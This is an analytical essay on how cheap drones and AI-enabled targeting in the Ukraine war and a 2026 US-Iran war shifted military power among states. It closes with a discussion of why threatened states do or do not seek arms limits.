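The strike on a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab illustrates the point about data. On 28 February a US cruise missile hit the school and killed more than 170 people, most of them children, according to Klare. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives 156 dead, including 120 children. The building had once belonged to a military base, and a preliminary Central Command assessment found that US intelligence maps did not show it had become a school. Klare writes that the assessment also found the building was on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and by late November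 the Pentagon still had not published its findings. Even a perfect algorithm using those maps could have chosen the same building. Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* notes that people were involved in the decision, but nobody checked the old data against recent satellite images.

The evidence on judgment fits the theory less well. If human judgment has become more valuable, armies should presumably be using more of it. Instead, the 18th Airborne Corps reduced a job for 2,000 people to one for 20, and officers in Gaza described approving targets in seconds. Goldfarb and Lindsay could reply that armies are neglecting something valuable and that civilians are dying as a result. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to disprove, because both careful and careless armies would seem to confirm it.

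A better test would compare error rates between units that spent more and less time on each target. No army in these wars has published such figures. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi 2026) looked at early US use of AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians. Reported harm rose, but that alone doesn't show that AI caused it.

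Goldfarb and Lindsay also predicted that a clever enemy would change the problem once AI had learned to solve it. The EurAsian Times' *U.S. Draws Up New Iran “Hit List”* (2026) reports that by late May 2026 the targets left in Iran included underground facilities, scattered mobile launchers and rebuilt sites. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* reports that Russian troops have begun painting vehicles with zebra stripes, which may confuse the recognition software in AI terminal guidance.

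### Thousands of targets, but no victory

The bombing badly damaged Iran's armed forces, but Boot writes that it did not bring down the government or secure Iran's stock of nearly 1,000 pounds of enriched uranium. Iran responded by closing the Strait of Hormuz.

Munitions ran low after a few weeks of fighting. The US Army fired its entire stock of the new Precision Strike Missile, and US forces launched more than 850 Tomahawks. Even if every Tomahawk had hit a different target, they would account for less than 7% of the 13,000 targets, so cheaper bombs and missiles must have hit most of them. Long-range missiles are the weapons the United States would most want against an enemy whose air defences could keep US aircraft away, and replacing the ones it fired will take years.

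The United States also ran short of targets when it resumed heavy strikes around the strait in July. After two weeks, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, advised stopping because his forces had hit most of the targets there, according to Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026). O'Connor applies this claim to all of Iran, but Axios reports that a fifth of the targets designated for the main campaign had never been struck. JINSA's *Iran War Update 7.27.26* (2026) lists shrinking munitions stocks alongside the campaign's falling effectiveness. Cooper said the strikes had greatly reduced Iran's ability to attack ships, but such attacks rose sharply in October.

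Better software could have produced a longer list of targets for Cooper, but it couldn't have predicted how many more strikes would persuade Iran to reopen the strait, or whether any number would. Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

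## How much of the damage is due to AI, and can incumbents adapt?

Most of the damage incumbents have suffered in Ukraine and the Gulf would have happened without AI. People steering cheap drones did much of it, and missiles and mines did most of the rest. The clearest effect of AI so far has been to find targets faster, which has mainly helped states that already had plenty of bombs. The table sorts the main advantages by what damaged them.

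| Advantage | Main cause of the change | What AI added | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massing armour near the front | Piloted drones, and the artillery they direct | Fewer drones and less skill per hit, after the large formations had already broken up | High |
| Safe supply roads far behind the front | Long-range winged drones | Guidance onto moving trucks, probably essential for many hits | Medium |
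| Russian command of the western Black Sea | Missiles, mines and piloted boats, helped by poor Russian defences | Almost nothing up to early 2024, possibly some hits on ships in 2026 | High for the early losses, low for 2026 |
| Open passage through Hormuz | Mines, missiles and drones | Nothing that public evidence shows | Medium |
| Remote Russian bomber bases | Smuggled, piloted drones and surprise | Perhaps guidance for drones that lost their signal | Medium |
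| US bases near Iran | Ballistic missiles and long-range drones | Nothing that public evidence shows, and little need for it | Medium |
| Finding many targets quickly (a gain for incumbents) | AI-enabled targeting, on top of existing satellites and aircraft | Longer target lists from smaller staffs | High on direction, low on size |

Only the losses on the distant supply roads appear to have required AI. The table may still understate AI's role, because wreckage rarely shows what software a weapon carried, and an army with good software has reasons to keep quiet about it, although drone makers have reasons to publicize theirs.

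### Have drones revolutionised war?

In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) tested the popular claims that drones favour the attacker, help weak states against strong ones and make close combat unnecessary. They rejected all three after studying the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, the territory over which Azerbaijan and Armenia fought in 2020.

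Their explanation is that aircraft and air defences have competed since the 1960s to find the enemy without being found, and a drone is one more aircraft in that competition. It is effective only when supported by jammers, radars, artillery and trained crews. Azerbaijan had all of these. It spent more than three times as much on defence as Armenia in 2020, and Turkey lent it electronic warfare units and skilled operators. Late in the war Armenia fielded better jammers and missiles, and the drones became less effective. Fog kept the drones out of the decisive battle, for the city of Shusha. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces had to take the city at close range from 2,000 defenders, who could use their tanks again. Five years later, fog also protected Russian vehicles from drones near Pokrovsk.

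The study covers large drones, which weigh over 600 kilograms and stay in the air for many hours. The argument has held up well for that class. Meduza (2025) reports that Ukraine's Turkish-made Bayraktars failed once they faced dense medium-range air defences. The 45 Reapers that the United States lost in the Iran war may be another example, although the cause of those losses isn't public.

The claim about weak and strong states has done worse. Ukraine pushed the Black Sea Fleet out of Sevastopol almost without a navy, and destroyed bombers deep inside Russia with small drones. Calcara and colleagues had written that drones alone could not overcome conventional inferiority. Strictly speaking that is still true, because Ukraine also had Western missiles, satellite data and internet links. But small drones have narrowed the gap more than the study would lead one to expect. (It was explicit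 that it covered only the drones of its time.)

On land, drones have mostly helped the defender, so the study was right that they don't automatically favour attack. It expected this because air defences would defeat drones, whereas in Ukraine drones have helped defenders by defeating tanks. But the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (2025) found that Russian drone attacks just behind the front were helping Russian troops advance on important towns. Both armies still need infantry for close combat, to take and hold ground.

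### Biddle's tanks and shells

Calcara and colleagues borrowed much of their theory from Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University. Biddle argues that armies have survived modern firepower since the First World War by spreading out, hiding and combining infantry, armour and artillery. He argues that an army's skill at this explains victory and defeat better than whether it has the newest weapons.

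In *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (Military Times, 2023), Biddle supported this with loss rates. Russia and Ukraine had each lost more than half of their original tanks in a year and a half. But in 1943 alone, Germany lost 113% of the tanks it had at the start of the year, and few people concluded that the tank was finished. Biddle also estimated that Ukrainian artillery caused about eight Russian casualties per hundred rounds, compared with three in the Second World War and two in the First, which he saw as a slow, steady trend.

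One weakness of the tank comparison is that a loss rate can fall because an army has stopped risking its tanks. Germany took its 1943 losses while still attacking with tanks in large numbers, whereas Russia now attacks mostly without them. A low Russian loss rate under those conditions would be a sign that the tanks had become less useful.

The artillery estimate is out of date. It assumed that artillery caused 85% of Russian casualties, and it relied on Ukraine's own count of those casualties. Small Wars Journal's *How the United States is Learning from Drone Warfare in Ukraine* (2026) reports that drones were doing most of the killing by June 2026. The estimate tracks casualties per shell, so it can't account for drones replacing shells.

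Biddle's main point, that armies adapt, still holds. Russia's smaller assault groups are an example of the dispersion he described. Skill matters too. RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* attributes some of Ukraine's recent improvement to drones, but much more of it to combining them better with infantry and artillery. Biddle's theory explains less well what armies lose by dispersing. A scattered army survives, but it can't gather the force to break through, which was the purpose of an incumbent's armour.

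Sceptics reply that drones may dominate in Ukraine because neither side is good at manoeuvre. An article in War on the Rocks draws a parallel with cavalry, citing the historian Jeremy Black's remark that "the age of cavalry was really the age of bad infantry". The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues instead that the changes in Ukraine amount to a revolution in military affairs and will shape wars between more sophisticated forces. The two wars can't settle this, because no well-trained army with control of the air has yet attacked an enemy that has millions of small drones.

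### Why more autonomy would make things worse for incumbents

AI terminal guidance already weakens jamming, and navigation without satellites weakens it further because the drone then needs no outside signal. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that use autonomous guidance. Some Russian designs can also find, select and strike targets without an operator, which would make them autonomous weapons, but it isn't clear whether any drone over Kyiv chose its own target. The systems run on small hobbyist computers that cost about $100. A Ukrainian analyst whom Kryzhanivska cites thinks Russia flew dozens of the drones in daylight partly to calibrate their optical guidance.

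Autonomy would also remove the need for one pilot per drone. Goncharuk (2025), in *Chasing True AI Autonomy*, reports that Ukraine is seriously short of pilots and that a new one needs at least three months of training to reach a basic level. Goncharuk runs a company that develops autonomous systems, but Ukrainian soldiers describe the same shortage.

The number of pilots matters most when many drones have to arrive at once. Suppose a base can stop 90 drones in the few minutes that an attack lasts:

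drones that get through = drones that arrive together − drones the base can stop

If a defender can stop 90 drones, an attacker with 100 pilots, each flying one drone, gets 10 through. If each pilot could supervise five drones, 410 would get through, so five times as many drones would do 41 times as much damage. This example greatly simplifies the salvo equations, which *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis 2025) uses, among other models, to explain why large numbers of cheap drones challenge old ideas about concentrating force. A real defender would buy more interceptors, and 500 drones that share the same software might all fall for the same decoy.

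Nobody can meaningfully approve 500 targets in a few minutes. A rule requiring human approval would therefore restrict mass attacks, which have hardly begun, far more than the drones that have done the damage so far.

### Shooting the drones down

Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, claimed on 6 December that Ukraine was intercepting 95 to 100%, depending on the weather, of the propeller-driven Shahed-type drones that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*).

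Russia had already started switching to faster, jet-powered drones, and has launched thousands of them since late summer. President Zelensky said Ukraine stopped about 55% of the 2,730 launched in September, and Drapatyi puts the current rate at 80% or more. If Russia kept launching as many as in September, that improvement would cut the number getting through from about 1,230 a month to about 550. A jet drone is still at least four times as likely to get through as an ordinary one.

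According to Drapatyi, F-16 fighters account for 40% of the jet drones that Ukraine shoots down. The F-16, a crewed aircraft from the 1970s, is among Ukraine's best defenses against these drones, Russia's newest cheap weapon. But it needs a usable runway, and Drapatyi said air-to-air missiles for the fighters were in short supply.

AI has played a small part in interception so far. Maria Varenikova's New York Times report, reposted by JL (2026) in *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier*, describes a test of an interceptor drone made by the Ukrainian company SkyFall. The software spotted a decoy Shahed long before the pilot could have and marked it on the screen. The pilot flew closer, told the software to follow the decoy, then pressed a button to strike. SkyFall said its interceptors had made dozens of AI-assisted strikes between November 2025 and June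 2026, out of thousands of interceptions. The company says it can build 50,000 interceptors a month but has more trouble finding pilots. AI could therefore help the defence, as it helps the attack, by making up for a shortage of pilots.

Guns and lasers are cheaper per shot than missiles. Ukraine relied on heavy machine guns before interceptor drones became common, and some of its ground robots now carry guns with software that picks out small FPV drones. A Ukrainian laser has shot down its first jet drone, according to Kryzhanivska, but one success is little evidence of how lasers will perform in cloud or against many targets at once. In July 2026, Meduza reported in *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* that no army had found a weapon that reliably stops FPV drones near the front, where they come in low and in huge numbers.

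### What an interception costs

Russia makes its Geran-2, a version of the Shahed, for about $35,000, according to *Russian Drone Warfare* (2025). Shooting one down with a $3 million missile gives a cost-exchange ratio of about 0.01. Suppose the defender instead uses interceptor drones that cost $3,000 each and miss half the time, so that each interception takes two. (The defender's prices are illustrative.) The ratio becomes:

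35,000 / 6,000 ≈ 5.8

The attacker now spends almost six times as much as the defender.

The drones that get through change the result again. If Russia launches 100 and Ukraine stops 95, the attack costs $3.5 million. If each of the other five does $1 million of damage, the defender loses $5 million on top of about $600,000 for interceptors:

3,500,000 / 5,600,000 ≈ 0.63

So the attack still costs less than the damage. At an 80% interception rate the ratio would be 0.17, or somewhat more for jet drones, which presumably cost more than $35,000. Once interceptors are cheap, their price matters far less than how many drones they miss and what those drones hit, so air bases still need shelters and dispersal.

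The United States, Israel and the Gulf states fired hundreds of expensive missiles at Iranian Shahed drones in 2026. Ukraine offered them its cheap interceptor drones, hoping to get American Patriot systems in return, which it needs to stop ballistic missiles. The interceptor drones don't protect Ukraine or the Gulf bases from ballistic missiles.

### What the United States has bought

The Pentagon has been trying to buy cheap drones in bulk since August 2023, when it announced Replicator. It aimed to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years, but press reports around the deadline put deliveries in the hundreds.

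Its successor, the Drone Dominance Program, buys small one-way attack drones from companies that do well in flying competitions. Its target is more than 200,000 drones by 2027, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, though people often quote 300,000. The first competition led to orders for 22,320. By 25 August 2026, after the final delivery date, the companies had supplied 13,440, according to Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*. Ukraine now makes that many FPV drones in about 14 hours.

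Roblin blames a shortage of parts more than a lack of money or effort. Russia and Ukraine build their drones from cheap Chinese motors, batteries and chips, which US law forbids the Pentagon to use. The orders were partly meant to persuade American firms to start making these parts. The drones are improving quickly. In the first competition, only 24% reached 10 kilometres. In the second, all 11 models that flew the long-distance test reached 15 kilometres. The Pentagon now plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners.

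More has reached the Middle East. A Pentagon statement in Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026) lists deliveries of over 1,300 long-range attack drones, over 100 uncrewed vessels and more than 24,000 counter-drone systems, for about $782 million. About 94% of these items were defensive. The statement also claims that the new weapons have turned the cost-exchange ratio in America's favour, but gives no figures. In September alone, Russia launched twice as many jet drones as the number of attack drones the United States delivered to the region in the year.

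The planned Autonomous Warfare Command has produced only organisation charts and deadlines so far. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026, and each service will add its own component command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). A memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as its start date (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command needs legislation from Congress. Hegseth named the project preparing it after Agincourt, where English longbowmen beat a larger French army in heavy armour, though Vincent points out that France went on to win the war.

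### Why money may not be enough

The political scientist Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory can help assess which incumbents will recover. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), he argues that the spread of a new way of fighting depends on how much it costs and how much armed forces must reorganise to use it. If it is expensive but requires little reorganisation, rich incumbents keep their lead. If it is cheap but means breaking up old career paths and budgets, newcomers have the advantage because they have less to undo. Britain's navy pioneered the aircraft carrier but long used it to support its battleships, while the American and Japanese navies went further in building fleets around it.

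The theory fits the two wars well. AI-enabled targeting is expensive but speeds up work that military staffs were already doing, and the United States and Israel adopted it quickly. Small attack drones cost little, but they work best when soldiers, engineers and manufacturers work together to keep changing them, and Ukraine did this sooner than its richer allies. Goncharuk writes that Ukrainian start-ups test and revise their systems every week, while American firms struggle to get time on a realistic test range.

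American leaders seem to accept the diagnosis. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, quotes Hegseth as saying that Ukraine shows the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt", and reports that each service will create new career specialities for autonomy. Getting parts is a harder problem, and the theory doesn't capture it well. A rich state can pay for a million motors but may still have to wait until someone outside China builds a factory to make them. Ukraine has the reverse problem, because its model depends on Chinese components, as Kasapoglu notes in *Ukraine's Drone War*.

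Reorganising can also go wrong. Independent drone units produced much of the early tactical innovation in Ukraine. Russia plans to centralise its drone units, and War Room (2026), a US Army War College publication, expects this to give commanders more control and free more drone operators to serve as infantry. The American command will also put scattered drone efforts under one headquarters, although Hegseth has promised to move money and decisions closer to frontline units. The command isn't due to start work for another ten months, while Ukraine, by its own figures, raised its interception rate against jet drones from 55% to 80% in about three months.

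## Which states lose most, and which gain?

Russia has lost the most military power because of cheap drones and AI, and Ukraine has gained the most. The United States has also lost power, because it relies on distant bases more than any other state does, but it is better able to recover. China has probably gained, although it keeps enlarging a fleet that drones could threaten.

A state gains here if the new weapons let it do more against its likely enemies than it could in a world without them, and loses if they leave it able to do less. Iran can therefore count as gaining even though the war did it serious harm. Whether a state gains or loses overall depends on how much the new weapons threaten its legacy assets and how well it can use those weapons itself. That ability depends on drone factories, AI, combat data and a willingness to reorganise. States that are short of soldiers also benefit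 more from machines that replace them.

### Does AI favour big states?

Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, argues that, all else being equal, AI "strongly favors major powers over smaller rivals". Leaving nuclear weapons aside, he expects military power to depend on the capacity to make drones, on AI models and data centres, on combat data to train the models, and on the political ability to use all this when armed services and contractors prefer the old weapons. He compares early drone warfare with the early internet, where a few giants replaced many small firms, and expects military AI models in huge data centres to control enormous drone forces. (Ferguson is a technology investor with stakes in Nvidia and many AI start-ups, so he could profit if governments took this view.)

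He thinks large states can fall short in political ability. In his view, the US military is "increasingly crippled by its own obsolescence", much like Russia's. He names China as the most obvious beneficiary and Russia and Western Europe as clear losers, but leaves open whether America gains or loses.

He also expects falling chip prices to put capable AI inside every drone, which undercuts the rest of his argument. A drone like that doesn't need a data centre during an attack, and Russia already uses cheap onboard computers to guide some of its drones. Big states would still have an advantage in training the software, but smaller ones could buy or copy it afterwards. Scale would be decisive if tens of thousands of drones controlled by one system could beat smaller groups, but nobody has tried that in a war.

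### The case that cheap drones level the field

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Era of Drone Warfare Takes Root in Iran* describes an age of "precise mass", in which great powers, minor powers and armed groups can all field cheap precision weapons in large numbers. Zakaria's *Iran and the new arithmetic of war* points out that precision once meant a handful of Tomahawks or stealth bombers. In eight days of the Iran war, the United Arab Emirates reportedly detected 1,422 drones and 246 missiles, so 85% of the incoming weapons were drones.

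Even if everyone can have these weapons, weak states are likely to gain more than strong ones, because they had little precision firepower to begin with and strong states own more expensive targets. The Atlantic Council's *The Iran conflict exposes the new cost curve of war* adds that drones, public satellite images and cyber tools force stronger militaries to spend far more in response.

### What each view explains about the Iran war

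Iran's ability to keep hitting back fits the levelling argument well. Under the shah, Iran bought American fighters and tanks. After the 1979 revolution, sanctions cut off the spare parts, and Iran built its own drones and missiles instead. *The Unintended Consequences of Iran's Asymmetric Strategy and America's AI War* (Feldstein, 2026) reports that Iran had fired more than 1,300 missiles and launched over 4,400 drone attacks by the April ceasefire. Its attacks in the region struck more than 80 energy facilities and knocked out 17% of Qatar's liquefied gas shipments.

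But the two sides were still far from equal. Iran could use cheap weapons to punish its enemies and close a strait, but it couldn't protect itself. The United States hit 13,000 targets with the help of AI. The war killed most of Iran's senior leaders and did economic damage that Feldstein puts at $270 billion, or 57% of GDP.

Ferguson thinks the United States lost a war it should have won. He argues that with tens of thousands of AI-enabled drones a day, it could have found far more of Iran's mobile launchers and speedboats, protected shipping with "drone walls" and possibly kept Hormuz open. The defensive part of this is plausible, since Ukraine's interceptors show that low-cost drone defences can work, and Boot notes that the United States fielded none before the war. The offensive part is speculation. Ukraine uses its drones along a land front with crews close by, and Iran also closed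 the strait with mines, which a drone wall wouldn't remove.

Strategy probably explains more of the outcome than either theory of technology. *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* (Shuker and Milburn, 2026) traces Iran's approach to a 2005 doctrine that spread out command so the armed forces could keep fighting after losing their leaders. It also cites two officials familiar with the planning, who said Washington could probably have prevented the closure of Hormuz by placing naval forces there from the start. If they are right, existing ships might have done the job Ferguson wanted new drones to do.

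### Who makes the drones?

Published totals count different things, so they give only a rough sense of scale. TechRadar's *More than any other country in the world* reports an independent estimate of 5 or 6 million for Ukraine in 2026, while President Zelensky has said 10 million.

| Country | Output | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 8 to 15 million a year | All drones expected in 2026, probably mostly civilian | Ferguson |
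| Ukraine | 5 to 10 million a year | Military drones in 2026 | TechRadar, Zelensky |
| United States | about 100,000 a year | Combat drones | Euromaidan Press |
| Russia | about 30,000 a year | Long-range attack drones only, without FPV drones | Petriv |
| Iran | perhaps thousands a month | Capacity before the war | Feldstein |

China's position is stronger than its total suggests, because Ukraine and Russia both build their drones from Chinese parts. America's position is weaker, since the whole US military fielded only 16,000 drones in 2026, according to Boot.

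### Russia and the United States

Russia has lost much of the use of its armour, its main Black Sea base and about a tenth of its bombers. Ferguson adds that about a million people, many of them highly educated, left within months of the invasion, and that Russia now lags in everything from chips to AI models. But Russia mass-produces drones, and its army has years of experience using them and defending against them, so Ferguson goes too far in predicting that the war may leave it with resources, nuclear weapons and "virtually nothing else". Russia also has a growing reason to replace soldiers with machines. Ferguson, apparently drawing on Ukrainian figures, puts its monthly losses at 35,000 and its monthly recruits at about 29,000, which would shrink the army by about 6,000 a month.

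The United States has lost less but has more at risk. *The end of the American way of war?* (Talmadge and Karlin, 2026) argues that American strategy depends on fighting from bases and ships close to the enemy, and that the Iran war undermined the belief that those bases and ships are safe from attack. *'Slow-Motion Defeat'* (Kelly, 2026) warns that the big American bases in South Korea, Okinawa and Guam are just as exposed, and that China can fire far more than Iran could. According to *Latest Pentagon Report* (Erickson, 2026), the Pentagon judges that Chinese strikes would probably be effective 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles from the mainland. Guam is roughly 1,700 nautical miles away.

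The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* lists 11 aircraft carriers, 74 guided-missile destroyers and 7 older cruisers in the U.S. Navy. A nuclear carrier costs about $13 billion, and its aircraft and escorts cost another $16 billion, according to CSIS's *The Future of Seapower*. The Navy had planned to shrink its fleet of large surface warships from 85 to 70, partly because of doubts about whether they could survive. It has since changed its plans, and CBO's *The Navy's New Battleship Program* (2026) examines a proposal to buy 15 battleships at more than $18 billion each, or over $270 billion in total. These ships may still be useful in the open ocean, but buying them would give the United States more to lose if large warships become too vulnerable.

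The United States can recover faster than Russia because it has leading AI companies, working AI-enabled targeting, recent combat data and rich allies. Even Ferguson thinks it could have turned its air bases and carrier groups into launch platforms for tens of thousands of drones, so some older assets could carry the kind of weapons that threaten them.

### China, and a war over Taiwan

CSIS says China has more than 100 large surface warships and builds five a year, while the United States builds two or three. The Chinese total probably isn't comparable with the American total of 85, because it seems to include frigates, while the American one counts only cruisers and destroyers. The Congressional Research Service's *China Naval Modernization* (2025) reproduces Pentagon figures showing that China had 50 cruisers and destroyers in 2023, plus 49 frigates. China is still catching up quickly,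 and the Pentagon expects it to have nine carriers by 2035, up from three.

China has the drone industry and an AI industry that Ferguson describes as approaching parity with America's. Its main weakness is that it hasn't fought a war since 1979, so it has little combat data of its own. Erickson describes purges of senior officers and defence executives that have disrupted China's forces, though the Pentagon thinks those forces may end up stronger.

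Drones could help or hurt China in a war over Taiwan, depending on what kind of war it fought. In a landing, China would be the incumbent. It would need sea control long enough to carry an army across a strait about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, while Taiwan would need only sea denial. The distances would be short and the invasion route fairly predictable, as they were for Ukraine's drone boats.

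Taiwan's defence ministry has proposed buying more than 200,000 drones and over 1,000 drone boats across several years, according to Taiwan Security Monitor. That would be at least 16 boats for each of the 61 amphibious ships that the Pentagon counted in China's navy in 2023, though China could also use civilian ferries. Taiwan is a long way from having these drones and boats. On 27 August 2026 the opposition majority in its legislature passed its own drone act, which caps spending at NT$240 billion, or $7.56 billion (Focus Taiwan, *Legislature passes drone procurement bill with US$7.56 billion spending cap*, 2026). A week later the cabinet still hadn't decided whether to countersign the act. It asked separately for money to buy over 40,000 attack drones and 100 boats in 2027, which would be fewer than two boats per amphibious ship (Focus Taiwan, *Cabinet proposes US$19.12 billion supplementary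 budget*, 2026). According to an article in the Taipei Times (2026), the opposition's bill could leave the government unable to spend money on drones until 2028.

In a blockade, the advantage would shift to China. It would only have to frighten off merchant ships, as Iran did at Hormuz, and could keep most of its warships further away. Taiwan would need ships to keep arriving, and its drones could do little to protect them. Taiwan also has legacy assets to lose, including its navy, which *Top Ten Navies by Aggregate Displacement, 1 January 2026* (Hill, 2026) ranks twelfth in the world by tonnage.

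China would be the challenger in any kind of war it chose to fight against the United States. It would try to keep American aircraft and ships away, and cheap, accurate weapons suit that task. Drones may therefore make a landing less attractive to China and a blockade more attractive.

### Ukraine and the middle powers

Ukraine had few large ships or bombers to lose and badly needed to save soldiers. It also has more data on drone combat than most, if not all, of its rivals. Grey Dynamics' *Ukraine's Drone Economy* cites defence ministry figures of 819,737 strikes confirmed on video in 2025, and describes a system that sends reports of malfunctions straight to manufacturers. Ukraine's main weakness is money, since officials say their target of 20 million drones a year depends on allied funding. Ferguson also attributes Ukraine's success to Russian incompetence and poor AI. If so, Ukraine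 would gain less against a better enemy.

Iran gains from cheap drones but loses from AI-enabled targeting. It has restored 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz, according to intelligence reports that Feldstein cites. More autonomy could help Iranian drones find moving ships and American drones find Iranian launchers, but the United States has much better access to chips and models.

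Israel gains from AI-enabled targeting, and machines that replace soldiers are valuable to it because its population is small. But it can't move its air bases out of range of Iranian missiles. Ferguson writes, without giving evidence, that Israel has fallen behind in military technology.

Turkey was an early drone exporter. Ukraine bought its first Turkish Bayraktars in 2019 but now makes most of its own drones, according to Euromaidan Press' *Three years ago Ukraine bought Turkish drones*. Large drones like the Bayraktar have done badly against strong air defences, so Turkey's lead may not last. Turkey also has a sizeable navy, which Hill ranks just above Taiwan's.

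Western Europe's losses look smaller than Ferguson suggests. He is right that it makes few drones. The RAND analyst Michael Bonert says that Ukraine makes more than all NATO countries combined (Censor.NET's *Ukraine becomes drone superpower, enters NATO markets*). Britain, France, Italy and Spain also have six carriers between them. But Europe is preparing to defend itself against Russia, and on land drones have mostly helped the defender. CSIS points out that NATO navies are close to Russian ports and have excellent reconnaissance, so they could copy Ukraine's raids, though Russia could also raid NATO ports. Europe can buy the drones it doesn't make, and the EU has signed a $1.1 billion drone deal with Ukraine (TechRadar's *Ukraine confirms it will produce 10 million drones in 2026*).

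Small states with neither large forces nor an AI industry have few older military assets to lose, and they can now afford weapons that reach far beyond their borders, but so can their neighbours and local armed groups. A small country defending a coast or a mountain border probably gains, while one that depends on a few refineries and desalination plants, or on the protection of an American base, probably loses.

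### A ranking

The ranking runs from the largest net loser to the largest net gainer. It is a judgment about relative military power, not a calculation.

| Rank | State | Net effect | What decides it | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Russia | Large loss | Armour, fleet and bombers all hit, with weak AI | High |
| 2 | United States | Loss, partly recoverable | Exposed bases and few cheap drones, but strong AI | Medium |
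| 3 | Western Europe | Small loss | Slow to build drones, but mostly on the defensive | Low |
| 4 | Small states | Near zero on average | Geography and neighbours | Uncertain |
| 5 | Israel | Small gain | Better targeting, set against exposed bases | Uncertain |
| 6 | Turkey | Small gain | Established drone industry, but perhaps in the wrong class | Uncertain |
| 7 | Iran | Moderate gain | Can deny Hormuz, but is vulnerable to AI-enabled targeting | Medium |
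| 8 | China | Moderate to large gain | Drone industry and exposed American bases | Uncertain |
| 9 | Ukraine | Large gain | Mass production, combat data and few legacy assets | High |

The United States could move towards the middle within a few years if it learned to build cheap drones in bulk, because it already has most of the other things it needs. Russia would find that harder, since it would have to rebuild an AI industry under sanctions while fighting a war. China's place is the least secure. A failed landing on Taiwan could make it one of the largest losers, because it would lose ships from a fleet it has spent about 30 years modernising.

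## When do states threatened by a new weapon try to limit it?

Russia and the United States have probably lost more military power to cheap drones and AI than any other states, yet both resist a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. States have faced similar choices over artillery, aircraft, submarines and mines. When a new weapon threatened a state's existing forces, the state often wanted to limit it, unless it expected to benefit from the weapon or couldn't trust its rivals to comply.

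### Reasons to want a limit

According to the threatened-incumbent hypothesis, a state's view of limits on a new weapon depends on what the state could lose to it. According to the capability hypothesis, it depends on whether the state can build the weapon. The best test is a state that has a large older force and can also build the weapon that threatens it, because the first hypothesis predicts that the state will support limits and the second predicts that it will oppose them.

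A shortage of soldiers may also affect whether a state supports limits. A state with a small population might want autonomous weapons to do work it lacks people for, even if such weapons endanger its tanks. Britain had a similar reason to oppose a ban on expanding bullets in 1899. Its army was far smaller than those of the main continental powers, and it wanted firepower to make up the difference.

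A state that lacks a weapon may also want to restrain the states that have it, even if it has no legacy assets to protect. It will probably lose interest in a limit once it gets the weapon.

All four explanations treat a limit as a way to gain an advantage. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, points out that governments also use arms control to disarm or to make the balance of power more stable. One agreement can serve several purposes, as the 1972 treaty on missile defences did.

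### A simple decision rule

As an illustration, suppose that a state backs a limit if:

L > G + pH

L is the legacy value that the limit preserves. G is the gain the state expects from its own AI forces and would give up under the limit. p is the chance that a rival cheats undetected, and H is the harm to the state from then facing the weapon without having its own.

Take an incumbent with L = 10, G = 4 and H = 14. If a rival has an even chance of cheating undetected, the right-hand side is:

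4 + 0.5 × 14 = 11

The state refuses the limit. If better monitoring cuts that chance, p, to 0.2, the right-hand side falls to 6.8 and the state accepts. It accepts whenever p is below (10 − 4)/14, or about 0.43. Its old forces are in equal danger in both cases, so a threatened incumbent may refuse a limit even if it doesn't believe its tanks and ships are safe.

The state might refuse a limit even with good monitoring. If it expected to gain 8 from its own AI forces instead of 4, it would refuse even at p = 0.2, because the right-hand side would be 10.8. It would also refuse a limit that prevented too few losses. Requiring human approval of every attack would have prevented few of the losses in Ukraine and the Gulf, so L for that limit might be only 3, which is less than G alone.

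Nobody can measure these quantities, and the rule could explain any decision if the numbers were chosen freely. The rule is useful only where there is separate evidence of what a state owned, what it was building and how well it could watch its rivals.

### Russia asks for a freeze

In August 1898 Russia invited the other powers to a conference on limiting arms. In its note, which appears in Econlib's *The Czar and Disarmament*, Russia expressed an incumbent's fear, complaining of spending millions on weapons that "a single new discovery will to-morrow render valueless". The following January, it proposed freezing the size and budgets of armies and navies and banning new firearms, stronger powders, explosives dropped from balloons, and submarine torpedo boats.

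A freeze would have protected Russia's lead in troop numbers and spared it a contest in quality that it could barely afford. By its own official count, Russia had more than a million soldiers in peacetime, while France and Germany had just under 600,000 each. But it spent only about 770 francs a year on each soldier, compared with 1,160 in Germany and 2,045 in Britain.

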